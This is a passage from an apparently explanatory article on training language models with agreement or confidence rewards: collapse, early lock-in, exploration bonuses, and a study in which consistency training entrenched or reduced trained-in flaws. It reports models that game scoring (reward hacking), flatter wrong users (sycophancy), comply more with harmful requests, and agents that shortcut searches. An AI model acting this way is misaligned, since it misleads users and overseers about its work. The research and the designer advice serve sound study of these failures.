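To see whether such rewards correct mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But training can help with other problems. When they trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

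The number of training problems also matters. In their study, training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more ended in collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the parameters that all problems share. A change that moves every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular number, is rewarded on every problem, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer to each, so the shared preference has more time to take over, and in the extreme the model gives the same answer to every problem.

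The evidence for this explanation comes from a mathematical model, simulations and a small Transformer. In the Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Calculations made before training could be used to rank runs by their risk of collapse, but they underestimated how often it would occur.

### Early lock-in

The table for the bridge question assumes that Leeds wins every vote, but a small group can favour York by chance. With the same starting shares, York outnumbers Leeds in about 29% of groups of eight and ties with it in another 16%. A few such groups early in training could put York ahead permanently.

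Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how likely that is. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the second-placed answer wins with a probability of about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the log ratio of their probabilities, $\eta$ is the training step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Leeds and York, $g=\log(0.4/0.3)\approx0.29$. Smaller steps average over more votes, which makes the initial leader more likely to win. If York had a 30% chance of winning at one step size, a step a quarter as large would reduce it to about 15%.

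In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of the other cities also changes the probabilities of Leeds and York, sometimes by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues tested predictions of the outcome on three language models answering multiple-choice questions. A formula that ignored the shared parameters predicted outcomes badly. A simulation that included them predicted, before training, which answer a model would settle on for each question. Its predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

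A question counted as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, the models' answers did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions. The models answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning, so answers may take longer to lock in when they follow a long argument.

### What exploration can save

One response is to add an exploration term to the training, which keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that if this term treats all answers alike, it preserves their ranking. In the bridge example, it could keep York among the attempts but couldn't move it ahead of Leeds.

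Exploration also has to be strong enough. One option is a bonus for rare answers. With groups of $G$ attempts, their model predicts that the bonus prevents collapse onto one answer only if its weight exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

which is about 0.37 for groups of 16. This applies if the designer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the designer adds it afterwards, the weight has to be about two to three times as large. As the answers become more alike, the standard deviation falls, so the division magnifies the reward for agreement but not the bonus. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often, changes how fast the answers collapse but not whether they do.

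Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus with TTRL on MATH-500. It prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but it made a single attempt less accurate. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if something can later pick the right answer out of the 32.

### Why wrong votes can still train a model well

This makes the early success of majority voting puzzling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that looking at one question at a time is misleading because each update sums the contributions of many questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

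One study compared the updates that majority votes and correct answers would produce from the same attempts. After correcting for the random choice of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction in all five models, within the margin of error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

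The explanation is that the errors cancel. Let $R$ be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update from correct answers. For $B$ questions, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority,

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one question's error and of its correct contribution. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors on different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ does the same for the correct contributions. If $\rho_e=0$, $R$ shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ levels off at $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and no batch size removes it.

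In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority voting were about as poorly aligned as the updates from a random reward. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share using one rule based on response length for every question destroyed it.

The result covers single updates, not a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from majority voting and from correct answers agreed at every checkpoint they examined, yet the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead on new questions. The result is therefore compatible with the collapse that He and colleagues saw over much longer training. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. Their comparison also leaves out questions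 that the model never answered correctly, because training on correct answers produces no update for them. Majority voting can still produce an update for these questions, but it can only reinforce a wrong answer.

They also expect training to fail when many questions share a misconception. A model that confuses office addresses with birthplaces would make that mistake about many engineers, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling. The same reasoning suggests that a large batch won't prevent this problem when an agent earns an ungated reward for acting on its beliefs. Writing "enough" after the first search and then answering is the same shortcut on every question, so the updates that reinforce it would also add up.

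### Consistency training on flawed models

The experiments so far concern right and wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied whether training for agreement also strengthens bad behaviour. They trained flaws into 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

Five of the methods fine-tune a model on its own answers. For example, one keeps the answer in which the model is most confident, another keeps answers that agree across formats, and a third has the model revise its own draft. The other two methods train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, one by matching its answers and the other by matching its internal activations.

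Each model had one of four flaws. Some exploited loopholes in how their work was scored (reward hacking). Some gave broadly harmful responses after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice (emergent misalignment). Some relied on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. The rest were sycophantic and agreed with users who were wrong. For example, if a user said that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, a sycophantic model would confirm it, although the answer is 6.

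| Flaw | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Misleading cue | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens variable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks varied widely. Responses from two model sizes also differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

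They also derive a condition for methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be flawed, selection makes the flaw more common, and choosing from more answers makes this worse. If they are less likely to be flawed, selection makes the flaw less common. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are flawed and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. It keeps a flawed answer $1-0.6^3\approx78\%$ of the time if flawed answers always score higher than sound ones, and $0.4^3\approx6\%$ of the time if they always score lower. If the score is unrelated to the flaw, the share stays at 40%.

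In most of Africa and Mani's measurements, the score was nearly unrelated to the flaw, so selecting answers by score should have changed little. In a test on reward hacking, generating a single answer without selection reduced the flaw about as much as choosing among several. They therefore attribute much of the effect to fine-tuning on self-generated answers, which differ from the model's usual output even without selection.

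Sycophancy seems to be an exception. Fine-tuning on one unselected answer per prompt lowered it by 0.7 points, while keeping the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. The paper takes this as evidence that scoring and selection cause the rise. But revising a draft involves no choice among answers, and selection should have little effect because the scores were mostly flat, so the cause remains unclear.

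The rise in sycophancy also depended on the starting model. It averaged 19.8 points in Llama base models and was close to zero in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work had found that training models to respond the same way with and without a cue reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani say their results differ because their models were already sycophantic, so even the responses without a cue were often sycophantic.

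Models with fewer reward hacks were not necessarily safer overall. After consistency training, the average compliance score on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. All of these flaws were artificial, and the study didn't test agents that act on stated beliefs.

### What a designer can do

The most direct option is to check a sample. If a person checks the majority answers to 100 training questions and finds 30 wrong, the true share of wrong majority answers is probably between 21% and 39%. The sample should include enough hard questions, because wrong majority answers are more common on them. The pattern of errors matters as much as their number, because only unrelated errors cancel out in a large batch. A designer can then use a success-gated reward on the checked questions and no consistency reward on the rest.

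External tools can check far more attempts if the task produces something they can run. Software can test programs and verify formal proofs, and He and colleagues report early signs that rewards based on such checks avoid collapse. A search tool could confirm that a retrieved passage names York as the engineer's birthplace, though the passage may be false. Tools can also choose among the attempts that exploration produces, which makes exploration worthwhile.

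If neither is possible for the whole training set, the designer can train briefly and stop. The designer can't use the agreement reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. A few dozen questions with known answers, kept out of training, are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Without known answers, warning signs include the same answer to unrelated questions, responses that get shorter or repeat themselves, and groups in which every attempt agrees. Stopping limits the damage to the model's general ability, but the model is unlikely to recover on questions where it has already settled on a wrong answer. The designer therefore needs to check for false majorities before training or in its first steps.
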